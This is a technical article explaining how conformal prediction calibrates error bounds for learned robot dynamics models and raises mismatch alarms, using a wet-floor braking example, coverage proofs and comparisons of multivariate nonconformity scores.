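# Conformal prediction for detecting when learned dynamics models stop matching reality

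## Learned dynamics models and what a conformal guarantee says

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model's past errors to bound its next error. It works with any model and assumes very little about the data. In robotics and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, the model is often a learned dynamics model, also called a transition model. This is a function fitted to data that predicts a system's next state from its current state and action. When the real system stops behaving as it did in the data, prediction errors grow, and a program can check them against a bound on their normal size while the system runs.

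Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, credit Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering conformal prediction. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) dates the first papers, by Vovk with Gammerman, Vapnik and Saunders, to 1998 and 1999. It traces the version now in common use, which needs less computation, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Control engineers adopted the method later, and Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey their work in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. A newer review, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), lists safety filters for reinforcement learning and runtime verification of autonomous systems among the method's current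 uses.

### A robot, a wall and a wet floor

In the usual notation, used in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), f(x, u) is the real next state after action u in state x, f̂(x, u) is the learned model's prediction, and ε(x, u) is the error between them. A controller is the program that picks u. With a learned model, it typically simulates many action sequences with f̂, carries out the first action of the best one, observes the resulting state, and repeats. This is a closed loop because the actions depend on observed states and predictions, and determine the next data. An open-loop controller computes its whole sequence of actions before the system starts moving.

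Two further components supervise the controller. A shield blocks or replaces actions at runtime if it predicts they are unsafe. A predictive monitor only predicts whether the system will soon break a requirement, and leaves the response to something else, such as a switch to a failsafe mode. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) intend this use in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*.

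Suppose a small robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its model was learned from data on a dry floor, where the brakes slow it by 4 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v under braking a is v²/(2a), so the model predicts 0.5 m. The shield has to keep the robot 0.3 m clear of the wall, so it orders full braking at 0.8 m. On the dry floor, the robot stops 0.3 m from the wall. If the floor is then mopped and braking falls to 2 m/s², the robot needs 1 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The shield doesn't prevent the collision because it uses the same outdated braking figure as the controller.

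The wet floor is a case of model mismatch, meaning that the real transition behaviour differs from the learned model by more than it did on the calibration data, the held-out data that fix what counts as a normal error. A model that had learned a deceleration of 3.8 m/s² instead of 4 would be slightly wrong every day, but the calibration errors would already include that mistake, so it would not count as mismatch. While the robot cruises at constant speed, the model may predict as well on a wet floor as on a dry one, but braking quickly exposes the mismatch. In the first 0.1 s time step, the model predicts a drop from 2 to 1.6 m/s, but the real speed falls only to 1.8 m/s, and the robot has covered only 0.19 m by then.

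### The requirement as a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements that cover a whole stretch of time, such as "always at least 0.3 m from the wall". Its smallest parts are predicates, which are statements about a single moment. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) defines each predicate through a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the predicate holds and negative when it does not. For the robot at distance d from the wall, h = d − 0.3. The operators "not", "and" and "until" combine predicates into formulas. Each "until" has a time window, and if all windows are finite, a finite recording is enough to decide whether a run met the requirement.

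Unlike a true-or-false verdict, the robustness value also measures how close a run came to the opposite verdict. It is positive when the run satisfies the formula, negative when the run violates it, and larger in size the more one could disturb the run before the verdict changed. Cairoli and colleagues give the rules for computing it. A predicate has the value h. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of the two values. For "φ until ψ", one takes, at each moment of the window, the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value up to then, and keeps the largest result.

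The two operators that matter most in practice, "eventually" and "always", follow from these. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ". Because "true" has an infinitely high value, it is never the smaller value when "until" takes a minimum, so the result is the highest value of φ over the window. "Always φ" means "not eventually not φ". Each "not" flips the sign, and flipping the sign before and after taking a maximum gives a minimum, so "always φ" takes the lowest value of φ over the window.

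If the robot starts braking earlier, 1.2 m from the wall, the distances run as follows.

| Time since braking began | 0 s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 0.75 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted distance, dry floor (m) | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Real distance, wet floor (m) | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The lowest value of d − 0.3 is +0.4 in the prediction and −0.1 in reality. The robot does not crash this time, but it breaks the requirement, and the model was half a metre too optimistic about it. Add a second demand, "eventually slower than 0.1 m/s within one second", with h = 0.1 − v. Its best value is +0.1 on both floors, reached at standstill. The conjunction of the two demands then has the value +0.1 on the dry floor and −0.1 on the wet one. (The minimum here compares metres with metres per second, so in practice somebody has to choose a sensible scale for each predicate.)

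### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Both the speed after one step and the robustness of a whole run are quantities that a model can get wrong. Split conformal prediction bounds the error in the same way for either. For the speed it goes like this:

1. **Train.** Fit f̂ on one part of the data, then leave it alone.
2. **Score.** Take k cases that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute a nonconformity score for each: a number that is large when the observed outcome disagrees with the prediction. Here it is the absolute difference between observed and predicted speed.
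3. **Sort** the k scores from smallest to largest.
4. **Pick the threshold.** Choose a miscoverage level δ, the allowed probability that the true outcome falls outside the region. Take the score of rank p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it C.
5. **Predict.** For a new case, the prediction region contains every outcome whose score would be at most C. Here that is the predicted speed plus or minus C.

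With 99 braking steps from the dry floor and δ = 0.05, the rank is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.06 m/s and the model predicts 1.6 m/s, the region runs from 1.54 to 1.66 m/s. The wet-floor reading of 1.8 m/s lies far outside it.

The data is split into training and calibration sets because a model usually fits the data it learned from better than new data, so scores on the training set would be too small. The same problem arises if an engineer compares two finished models on the calibration set, keeps the better one and then calibrates it on the same cases. The guarantee then no longer holds, a point Angelopoulos and colleagues leave to readers as an exercise. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model for every candidate outcome. It makes better use of the data but needs far too much computation for most robots, and the survey by Lindemann and colleagues uses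 the split version throughout.

### Why the threshold works

The proof is a counting argument. Call the new case's score R₀ and the calibration scores R₁ to Rₖ, and assume for now that no two are equal. If all k + 1 scores come from the same source, in no particular order, then R₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to k + 1 (largest), so each rank has probability 1/(k + 1).

The new score R₀ is at most C, the p-th smallest calibration score, exactly when fewer than p calibration scores lie below it, which makes it one of the p smallest of all k + 1 scores. This has probability p/(k + 1), which is at least 1 − δ because p is at least (k + 1)(1 − δ). Rounding p up to a whole number adds less than 1/(k + 1) to this probability, so the region is hardly more cautious than necessary. Ties can only increase coverage.

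The "+ 1" accounts for the new case itself, and leaving it out is an error that matters with small samples. With k = 20 and δ = 0.05, the smallest threshold that covers 95% of the calibration scores is the 19th smallest score, which covers a new case with probability 19/21, about 90.5%. The correct rank is 20, which gives 20/21, about 95.2%.

The argument also sets a minimum number of calibration cases. If p exceeds k, there is no score of that rank, and the only valid threshold is infinity. For p to be at most k, (k + 1)(1 − δ) must be at most k, which rearranges to k ≥ 1/δ − 1. So 95% coverage takes at least 19 calibration cases, 99% takes 99, and 99.9% takes 999. Choosing a better score doesn't lower this minimum, because the new score exceeds all k earlier ones with probability 1/(k + 1), and without further assumptions the data can't be used to bound by how much. The requirement can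 be hard to meet for a robot, where one case may be a complete run with a human standing by.

### Exchangeability

Cases come "from the same source, in no particular order" if they are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker condition than being independent draws from one distribution. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, explains that averaging several distributions under which cases are independent and exchangeable gives a distribution under which they are still exchangeable but usually dependent.

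Suppose somebody either mops the floor or does not each morning, and the robot then makes twenty separate braking tests from the same speed. The tests are dependent, since the first result reveals a lot about the other nineteen, but they are still exchangeable, because every ordering of the results is equally likely. The first nineteen can therefore calibrate a bound for the twentieth at δ = 0.05, whether the floor is wet or dry. Nineteen tests from yesterday cannot do this for a test today, because the floor may have been wet on one day and dry on the other.

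Successive time steps within one braking run are not exchangeable either, because the speed falls in a fixed order, from 2 to 1.6 to 1.2 m/s. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists two obstacles to using conformal prediction on dynamical systems, among others: this dependence along a trajectory, and a state distribution that shifts as the system moves. A common way to handle the dependence is to treat each whole run as a single case. Closed-loop control adds another difficulty, because a controller that reacts to the predictions changes which states come next.

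### Three meanings of "95%"

The rank argument proves **marginal coverage**, which means that the 95% is an average over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Checking it requires repeating the entire procedure with fresh calibration data each time. Lindemann and colleagues did this for a simulated robot that has to visit two places whose positions are known only through noisy sensors. The score was the larger of the two position errors, and the target coverage was 95%. Over 500 repetitions, coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. The expected scatter with 500 repetitions is about one percentage point, so all three figures are consistent with the theory.

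**Coverage for a fixed calibration set** is closer to what an engineer wants to know, since a robot normally goes out with one threshold from one calibration set. If the cases are independent (exchangeability alone is not enough) and the scores are continuous, the threshold's long-run coverage varies randomly between calibration sets. It follows a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 − ⌊(k + 1)δ⌋ and ⌊(k + 1)δ⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With the minimum of 19 cases and δ = 0.05, this is Beta(19, 1), and the chance that long-run coverage is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. About one engineer in seven would deploy a "95%" bound that misses more than a tenth of the time, and could not tell from the calibration data. With 99 cases the chance drops to about 2.5%. The spread of the distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k.

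Choosing a higher rank gives a guarantee for the specific threshold in use. Replacing the level 1 − δ with 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2k)) gives a threshold that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set, covers at least a share 1 − δ of new cases. For k = 1,000 and δ = β = 0.05, the level rises to 98.9%, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score instead of the 951st. Sharper corrections exist for small δ. Because simulated calibration runs are often easy to produce, the plain marginal version seems a poor default for any system that can collide with something.

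Conformal prediction does not guarantee **coverage in a given state**, such as 95% coverage while braking at a particular speed and distance. Suppose the robot cruises for 90% of its time steps and brakes for 10%. A region that covers every cruising step but only half of the braking steps still has 95% marginal coverage, although the shield depends on coverage during braking.

No refinement of the method can fully fix this. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method which guarantees coverage in every exact state, for every possible data distribution, has to return useless regions when the state varies continuously. The proof takes any state x and any outcome y, however absurd, and compares the real world with a second world that is identical except that in a tiny fraction η of cases the state is exactly x and the outcome exactly y. A continuous state otherwise hits x with probability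 zero, so in the second world x always leads to y, and the region at x must contain y with probability at least 95%. But k calibration cases differ between the two worlds with probability at most kη, so in the real world the region at x must contain y with probability at least 95% − kη. Since η can be arbitrarily small, that probability must be at least 95%. This holds for every outcome y, so the expected size of the region is infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues derive the same impossibility result from 1950s hypothesis-testing theory.

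The argument does not apply to coarse groups, because the calibration set contains many cases from each. One can sort the cases into bins fixed in advance, such as cruising and braking, and compute a separate threshold for each bin. Coverage then holds within each bin, but this takes more data because every bin needs its own 1/δ − 1 cases. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) object that earlier conformal bounds could not distinguish regions of high and low mismatch. They use camera images to calibrate locally with data from places that look alike. This suits a robot whose camera can detect a likely source of mismatch, such as a shiny floor.

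### What calibration adds to a model's own uncertainty

Many learned models output an uncertainty estimate, such as a standard deviation for each predicted speed. This estimate is only as reliable as the model that produces it. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.01 m/s but the actual errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the model's 95% interval contains the true speed about 30% of the time.

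Conformal prediction can use a model's reported standard deviation without assuming it is accurate. The score is the error divided by the reported standard deviation. In the case just described, the threshold comes out near 9.8, where a correct model would give about 2, so the region becomes five times wider. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) does this for a latent world model, which predicts in a compressed code of camera images. A second network supplies a covariance matrix that the paper says is "not assumed to be calibrated". The matrix sets only the shape of the error region, and conformal scores set its size. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies the same idea to whole trajectories. It bounds the gap between the path a simple nominal model predicts and the path the real system takes, again without assumptions about the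 model's quality, and the planner keeps that much extra distance.

So the coverage guarantee holds for a bad model as well as for a good one, but a bad model produces wider prediction regions. The engineer still has to trust that the calibration data represent the conditions in which the model is used. Ninety-nine steps of braking on a dry floor contain no information about a wet one, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds when the floor is wet. Some online methods adjust the threshold after each hit or miss and control the long-run frequency of misses instead.

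The lapse is useful for detecting mismatch. Tibshirani and colleagues show that a conformal region contains exactly the outcomes for which a permutation test on the calibration cases and the new case does not reject exchangeability at level δ. When an outcome falls outside the region, the test therefore rejects exchangeability, which is evidence that the new case does not belong with the old ones. The reading of 1.8 m/s on the wet floor falls outside the region, but so does an average of one dry step in twenty.

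## Turning one-step prediction errors into a mismatch alarm

The simplest mismatch detector compares prediction and outcome at every time step. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, computes the nonconformity score once the sensors report the actual next state, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold C. Danesh and Fern call this principle "anomaly detection by prediction failure" in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), for which they built reinforcement-learning benchmarks with anomalies that start at random times. ("Out-of-distribution" describes data unlike the training data.) *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), by Cai and Koutsoukos, had already used conformal prediction to give alarms in control systems a calibrated false-alarm rate, but its scores measured how unusual an input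 such as a camera image was, not the error in predicting the next state.

### One braking step on the wet floor

The first 0.1 s of wet braking leaves the robot's speed 0.2 m/s above the prediction. That is well over the threshold of 0.06 m/s from the 99 dry steps at δ = 0.05, so the program raises an alarm. (If the state had many dimensions, the engineer would also have to choose how to combine their errors into one score.)

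The same test can give a graded result, the conformal p-value, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study in detail. With scores that grow as the error grows, it is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (k + 1).

If none of the 99 dry steps had an error of 0.2 m/s or more, a new error of 0.2 m/s gets p = 1/100. Raising an alarm when p ≤ δ is equivalent to raising one when the score exceeds C. For δ = 0.05, p ≤ δ exactly when at most four of the 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, which means the new score exceeds C, the 95th smallest. Because p can't fall below 1/(k + 1), an error of 2 m/s would also get p = 0.01, so it makes sense to log the raw error as well.

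### What the guarantee covers

As long as the model still fits, meaning that the new step is exchangeable with the calibration steps, the probability of an alarm is at most δ. This bounds only false alarms and doesn't guarantee that a mismatch will be detected. A program that raised alarms at random with probability δ, without using any data from the robot, would also satisfy the bound.

The probability that a mismatch triggers an alarm, which statisticians call power, depends on how far the mismatch pushes errors beyond their normal size. Suppose the floor is only damp and braking falls from 4 to 3.5 m/s². After one step, the speed is 0.05 m/s above the prediction, which is below the threshold of 0.06. But the robot now needs 0.57 m to stop instead of 0.5 m, so if it brakes at 0.8 m, it stops 0.23 m from the wall, closer than the required 0.3 m, without any alarm. The false-alarm guarantee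 holds even for a bad model, but a more accurate one would have smaller normal errors and a lower threshold, so it could detect this mismatch.

Like marginal coverage, the bound holds on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues correct the p-values to be valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets, which somewhat reduces the test's power. With 1,000 calibration cases, their correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

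*Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the error test to decide when to stop relying on a neural network. The team filmed an oscillating spring, 42 cm long with both ends fixed, at 226 frames per second, as a stand-in for a swinging electric wire in a robot's path. Their network predicts five frames from the previous ten. It was trained on 100,000 simulated samples of a rigid body's motion, so the spring was outside its training data. When the prediction error exceeds C at δ = 10%, the system switches to a port-Hamiltonian model, which describes motion through stored energy and how energy flows and dissipates. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that can learn from little data, estimates the unknown energy function. Because this model is slow, the system uses it only after an alarm.

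Errors on the spring were far above the threshold, and most errors on the rigid body were below it. The researchers then fitted three models to the first 80% of 234 frames of the spring. The port-Hamiltonian model predicted the remaining frames well, while a retrained network and an ordinary Gaussian process did not. These results are decent evidence that the fallback model is useful, but weaker evidence about detection, because the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates and a spring differs a lot from a rigid body.

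Tan and colleagues also interpret a score above C as meaning that the prediction is an outlier with probability 1 − δ, which doesn't follow. Suppose 10 of 1,000 predictions involve changed dynamics and the test catches all 10. At δ = 10%, the other 990 predictions produce about 99 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real.

### A thousand steps, ten false alarms

Most robots make many predictions per run. With δ = 0.01 per step, a run of 1,000 steps produces about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms on average, whether or not the errors at different steps depend on each other. At ten steps per second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds. If the errors were independent, only about one run in 23,000 would have no false alarms.

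Lowering δ works in principle but needs a lot of data. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a 1,000-step episode to 5% requires δ = 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 per step, which takes at least 19,999 calibration cases. In practice, people often set the threshold at the largest error in held-out data. The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) does this for its dynamics-model detector. But successive steps from a few runs are not exchangeable, so even 20,000 of them would not justify the 5% figure.

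It is better to treat each episode as a single case and score it by its largest one-step error. Then 19 calibration episodes are enough for δ = 0.05. If the largest error across all of them was 0.12 m/s, the program raises an alarm at the first error above 0.12, without waiting for the episode to end. The chance of any false alarm in a new dry episode is then at most 5%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this choice as simple but conservative. The large errors that are normal during braking set the threshold for the whole episode, so a mismatch that doubles the small errors during cruising may not trigger an alarm. The calibration episodes must also be as long as the new one, because a longer episode has more chances to produce a large error.

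Another option is to count how many of the last 20 errors exceeded the per-step threshold. If errors were independent and δ = 0.01, an alarm set to trigger at three exceedances would go off falsely in about one dry episode in seven, and one set at four in fewer than one in a hundred. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance on a rough patch of dry floor, so false alarms would be more common than these figures suggest. Calibrating on whole episodes, with the highest count in each episode as its score, again fixes this.

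| Alarm rule | False alarms in a dry 1,000-step episode | Alarm after wet braking begins |
|---|---|---|
| One error above the per-step threshold, δ = 0.01 | about 10 on average | 0.1 s |
| One error above the largest in 19 dry episodes | none in at least 95% of episodes | 0.1 s |
| Four exceedances in 20 steps | none in over 99% of episodes, if errors are independent | 0.4 s |

Using the count delays the alarm. After 0.4 s of wet braking from 0.8 m away, the robot is 0.16 m from the wall and still moving at 1.2 m/s. The alarm at 0.1 s leaves more room to steer away. Even then, braking alone would not prevent a collision, because the robot needed 1 m to stop and had only 0.8 m.

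For weaker mismatches, pooling several errors is worth the delay. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten independently trained policies in each. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging their detector's scores over 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040 for anomalies of middle severity. Giving the models the action as well as the state raised AUROC by only 0.010 but shortened the detection delay by six steps.

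A threshold set from the calm start of the same run can cause false alarms, so the researchers instead compare each score with those from clean runs at the same time step. In their experiments, prediction errors drifted upwards within an episode even when nothing was wrong, particularly near contacts and near the end. When they compared late scores with early ones, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find anomalies in completely clean runs.

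### Accumulating evidence

A conformal test martingale combines p-values through a betting game. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the next p-value will be small. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform and independent, and no strategy makes money on average. The probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches c units is then at most 1/c, so an alarm set to sound at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely. One permitted bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p. With this bet, the nine steps of the wet braking manoeuvre where p is close to zero raise the wealth from one unit to a little over 30, so the alarm would not sound before a second manoeuvre.

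*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested such monitors on three tabular datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed partway through. At a 1% false-alarm level, the monitors needed 115 to 192 observations on average to detect the change, compared with 475 to 813 for an existing method that tracks how often the prediction regions miss. At ten steps per second, 115 observations take almost 12 seconds, which is soon enough to detect worn brakes but too late for a puddle. For the guarantee to hold strictly, the bettor should get one p-value per episode, not one per step.

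P-values computed from one fixed calibration set are not independent, because an unlucky calibration set makes all of them too small together. This dependence raises the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values that multiplies them and compares the product with its distribution under independence. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test cases as calibration cases, and both numbers large, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%. Martingale methods can avoid the dependence by adding each tested case to the calibration set.

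### CODiT: testing a window of observations

Some changes are visible only across several observations. A short video shows whether a car is skidding, for example, but a single frame doesn't. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore computes p-values for windows of 16 consecutive frames. It trains a neural network on normal driving to predict how a window has been altered: played at double speed, shuffled, reversed, reversed only in its second half, or left unchanged. The nonconformity score is the network's prediction error, which tends to be larger on windows with unfamiliar motion.

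At runtime, the program applies 20 randomly chosen alterations to the current window, computes a p-value for each, and combines them with Fisher's method. For each p-value, the researchers draw one random window from each calibration recording to keep the calibration cases independent. Their test on real skidding cars had only 14 calibration recordings, so no single p-value could fall below 1/15, or 0.067. Two p-values of 1/15 combine to 0.029, which is low enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

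With five p-values per window, AUROC on the skidding videos was about 0.91 when the network had learned all five alterations and 0.85 to 0.88 when it had learned three. On simulated driving with 13 calibration recordings, AUROC was 0.997 for fog and 0.989 for night, and the first alarm came an average of 0 and 1.4 windows after the change, respectively. The method also works on non-video data such as recordings of how people walk, where it separated patients with neurodegenerative diseases from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.84. A simpler baseline scored 0.76, although it did better on one of the three diseases.

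The false-alarm guarantee is less well supported than these results. Kaur and colleagues prove it for a single window and note that a sequence of windows would need a new calibration set for each one, which is too slow in practice. The proof also treats the 20 p-values as independent, which is doubtful because they all describe the same window. An unusual window from normal operation will probably score badly under many alterations. In their tests, the false-alarm rate was far below the nominal level with 14 calibration windows. It matched that level on average with about 862 windows, but many of those overlapped, which the theorem doesn't allow.

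CODiT also does not use the driver's commands. A hard turn of the steering wheel and a slippery road can both produce unusual motion. A dynamics model that includes the action predicts the effect of the turn, so only the skid appears as prediction error.

### Noise, an unfamiliar state or changed physics

Even with the action included, a single large error can have several causes. It may be one of the rare large errors that occur on a dry floor. The robot may be in a state that the training data hardly covered, such as braking at 3 m/s, where the model was always poor although the physics is the same. The physics may have changed, or a sensor may be faulty or manipulated. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) looks for false data by adding to the prediction error a term that grows when reported pedestrian counts violate a conservation law.

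Repetition helps to rule out noise, since a wet floor produces the same error at almost every braking step. To separate unfamiliar states from changed physics, Prinster and colleagues run a second monitor on the inputs alone, which for a dynamics model are the state and action. If the errors raise an alarm and the inputs look normal, they diagnose a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. If both monitors react, they diagnose inputs too far from the training data for the model to handle. In a closed loop this diagnosis is most reliable in the first moments after the change, because a robot that brakes badly soon reaches states it never visited on a dry floor, and then both monitors react to what is really changed physics. (Unfamiliar inputs also need not be dangerous.)

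Mittag and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity within the score. They trained a second model to predict the previous state from the next one. They hoped both models would have high errors on transitions that are merely hard to predict, so that the difference between the two scores would isolate real anomalies. The difference achieved the highest AUROC of the 15 detectors, 0.958, but the forward model alone was statistically indistinguishable on that measure and detected changes sooner. The researchers recommend the forward model.

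### Changes the robot never meets

An error test can detect a mismatch only in the states and actions that occur, so it can't detect that a wet floor has changed a robot's braking if the robot never brakes. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, which tested detectors on a simulated lunar lander, changes that depend on the action taken were hard to detect, even for detectors that easily found corrupted observations.

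The same problem arises in bandit settings, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. A good agent soon settles on the best action and stops trying the others, so it can miss a change in their rewards. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds forced exploration. At regular intervals, the agent plays each action in a small set, chosen so that any detectable change alters the average reward of at least one of them. A change detector monitors these rewards and restarts learning when it finds a shift. More frequent forced plays speed up detection but reduce the reward the agent earns.

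Forced exploration is sometimes unnecessary. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) studies a controller that cancels the predictable part of a system's output, leaving only random noise. If the system changes in a way that makes the controller worse, the output becomes larger than the noise, and averaging its square over a window reveals the change during normal operation. A change that leaves the old controller optimal can go undetected, but keeping that controller then loses no performance.

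The wet floor is a worse case than this because the change is harmless while the robot cruises but very harmful once it has to stop. A short brake test seems worthwhile here. If the robot brakes for one 0.1 s step 3 m from the wall, the 0.2 m/s error appears while the robot still has ample room for a wet stop, which takes 1 m. On a dry floor, the test slows the robot by 0.4 m/s, which it then has to regain. The robot would also need to repeat the test along the way, since a test 3 m from the wall can't detect a puddle 1 m from it.

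## Measuring error when the predicted state has many dimensions

The braking tests compared only speed. A wheeled robot's state also includes its position and heading, and a quadcopter model commonly has twelve coordinates, so the engineer needs a rule that turns a vector of errors into one score. Vectors have no natural order, so an error of 2 cm and 0.1 m/s is neither clearly larger nor smaller than one of 1 cm and 0.2 m/s. The score imposes an order by compressing the vector into one number, which always discards some information, as Meyer and Xu (2026) note in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*.

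The choice of rule affects the region's shape and size but not its coverage. The rank argument assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, and applying the same fixed formula to every case preserves exchangeability. A score that ignored position would still give 95% coverage and at most 5% false alarms, but its region would include every position, so no position error could raise an alarm.

### Balls, boxes and ellipsoids

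Let e be the observed next state minus the predicted one, and eⱼ its j-th coordinate. These are the main scores in use:

| Score | Formula | Shape of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | √(e₁² + … + e_d²) | ball |
| Scaled maximum | largest value of abs(eⱼ)/σⱼ | box |
| Mahalanobis distance | (e − ē)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − ē) | ellipsoid |
| Error over predicted spread | eᵀ Σ(x, u)⁻¹ e | ellipsoid that changes with state and action |
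| Negative log-density | −ln p(y given x, u) | any shape |
| Shape templates | smallest value of αₖ fₖ(e) | union of simple convex shapes |
| Distance to samples | smallest value of ‖y − ỹₗ‖ | union of balls |

σⱼ is the standard deviation of the errors in coordinate j, ē is the mean error, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how strongly the errors vary and how they vary together. In the last three rows, y is the next state, p is the probability density a model assigns to y, fₖ describes a shape, and the ỹₗ are next states sampled from a generative model.

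Suppose position and speed errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.01 m and 0.1 m/s. With plenty of calibration data, the 95% regions are as follows.

- **Ellipse.** The sum of two squared standard normal variables stays below 5.99 with probability 95%. The area is π × 5.99 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.019 m·m/s.
- **Box.** Each coordinate has to stay within its limits with probability √0.95, about 97.5%, which takes 2.24 standard deviations on either side. The area is (2 × 2.24)² × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.020.
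- **Ball.** The speed errors are ten times larger as numbers, so they set the radius almost alone. It comes to about 0.196, which gives an area of π × 0.196², or about 0.12.

The ball is more than six times as large as the ellipse, and nearly all of the excess lies in the position direction. This matters for detection. Suppose a change in the robot shifts every predicted position by 5 cm, five times the normal error, and leaves the speed alone:

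| Score | Area (m·m/s) | Position error that raises an alarm by itself | Chance of an alarm per step after the 5 cm shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.019 | 2.4 cm | over 99% |
| Scaled maximum | 0.020 | 2.2 cm | over 99% |
| Euclidean norm | 0.12 | 20 cm | about 6% |

With the Euclidean norm, the alarm rate rises only from 5% to 6%, because noise in the speed coordinate obscures the mismatch in position. The result also depends on the units. If the engineer records the same positions in millimetres, the position errors have a standard deviation of 10, the radius grows to about 19.6, and a speed error of 19 m/s does not raise an alarm. The other two scores give the same result in any units because their scales change with the data.

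The Euclidean norm remains popular because it is easy to use in proofs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses it in a shield. If a safety measure changes by at most L per unit of distance in state space, and the error's norm is at most Γ, then the error can change the safety measure by at most LΓ. This bound treats every error as if it pointed in the direction that affects safety most.

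The ellipse's advantage over the box grows when errors are correlated, for example when weak brakes leave a robot both too fast and too far along. With a correlation of 0.9, the area of the ellipse in the example shrinks to 0.008, while the box's area can't be smaller than 0.015. The ellipse also detects unusual combinations of errors. A position error of +2 standard deviations and a speed error of −2 lie inside the box, but their combined Mahalanobis score is 80, against a threshold of 6. Henderson, Mazoyer and Gamboa (2024), in *Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation*, prove that covariance-based ellipsoids have less volume than balls if the data follow an elliptical distribution.

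In higher dimensions, whether the box or the ellipsoid detects a mismatch more often depends on how many coordinates shift. With twelve independent normal errors and δ = 0.05, a shift of four standard deviations in one coordinate triggers the box's alarm with probability 88% and the ellipsoid's with probability 76%, because the other eleven coordinates add noise to the sum of squares. If all twelve shift by 1.5 standard deviations, the probabilities are 67% for the box and 96% for the ellipsoid. A single failing sensor resembles the first case, and a heavier payload probably resembles the second.

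The simplest way to build a box, the Bonferroni correction, allows each of d coordinates a miscoverage of δ/d, whatever the dependence between them. For twelve coordinates at δ = 0.05, each side of the box then extends 2.87 standard deviations from the centre. If the twelve errors always rose and fell together, 1.96 would be enough, so the Bonferroni box would have about 95 times the necessary volume. Copula-based methods take the dependence into account. They use data to estimate a copula, a function that describes how the ranks of several variables vary together, and then choose a level for each coordinate so that the box as a whole reaches 1 − δ coverage. The region is still a box, so it can't follow a diagonal cloud of errors.

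### Fitting scales and shapes on separate data

The scales and the covariance matrix, like the model, have to come from data outside the calibration set. Otherwise the threshold is too low.

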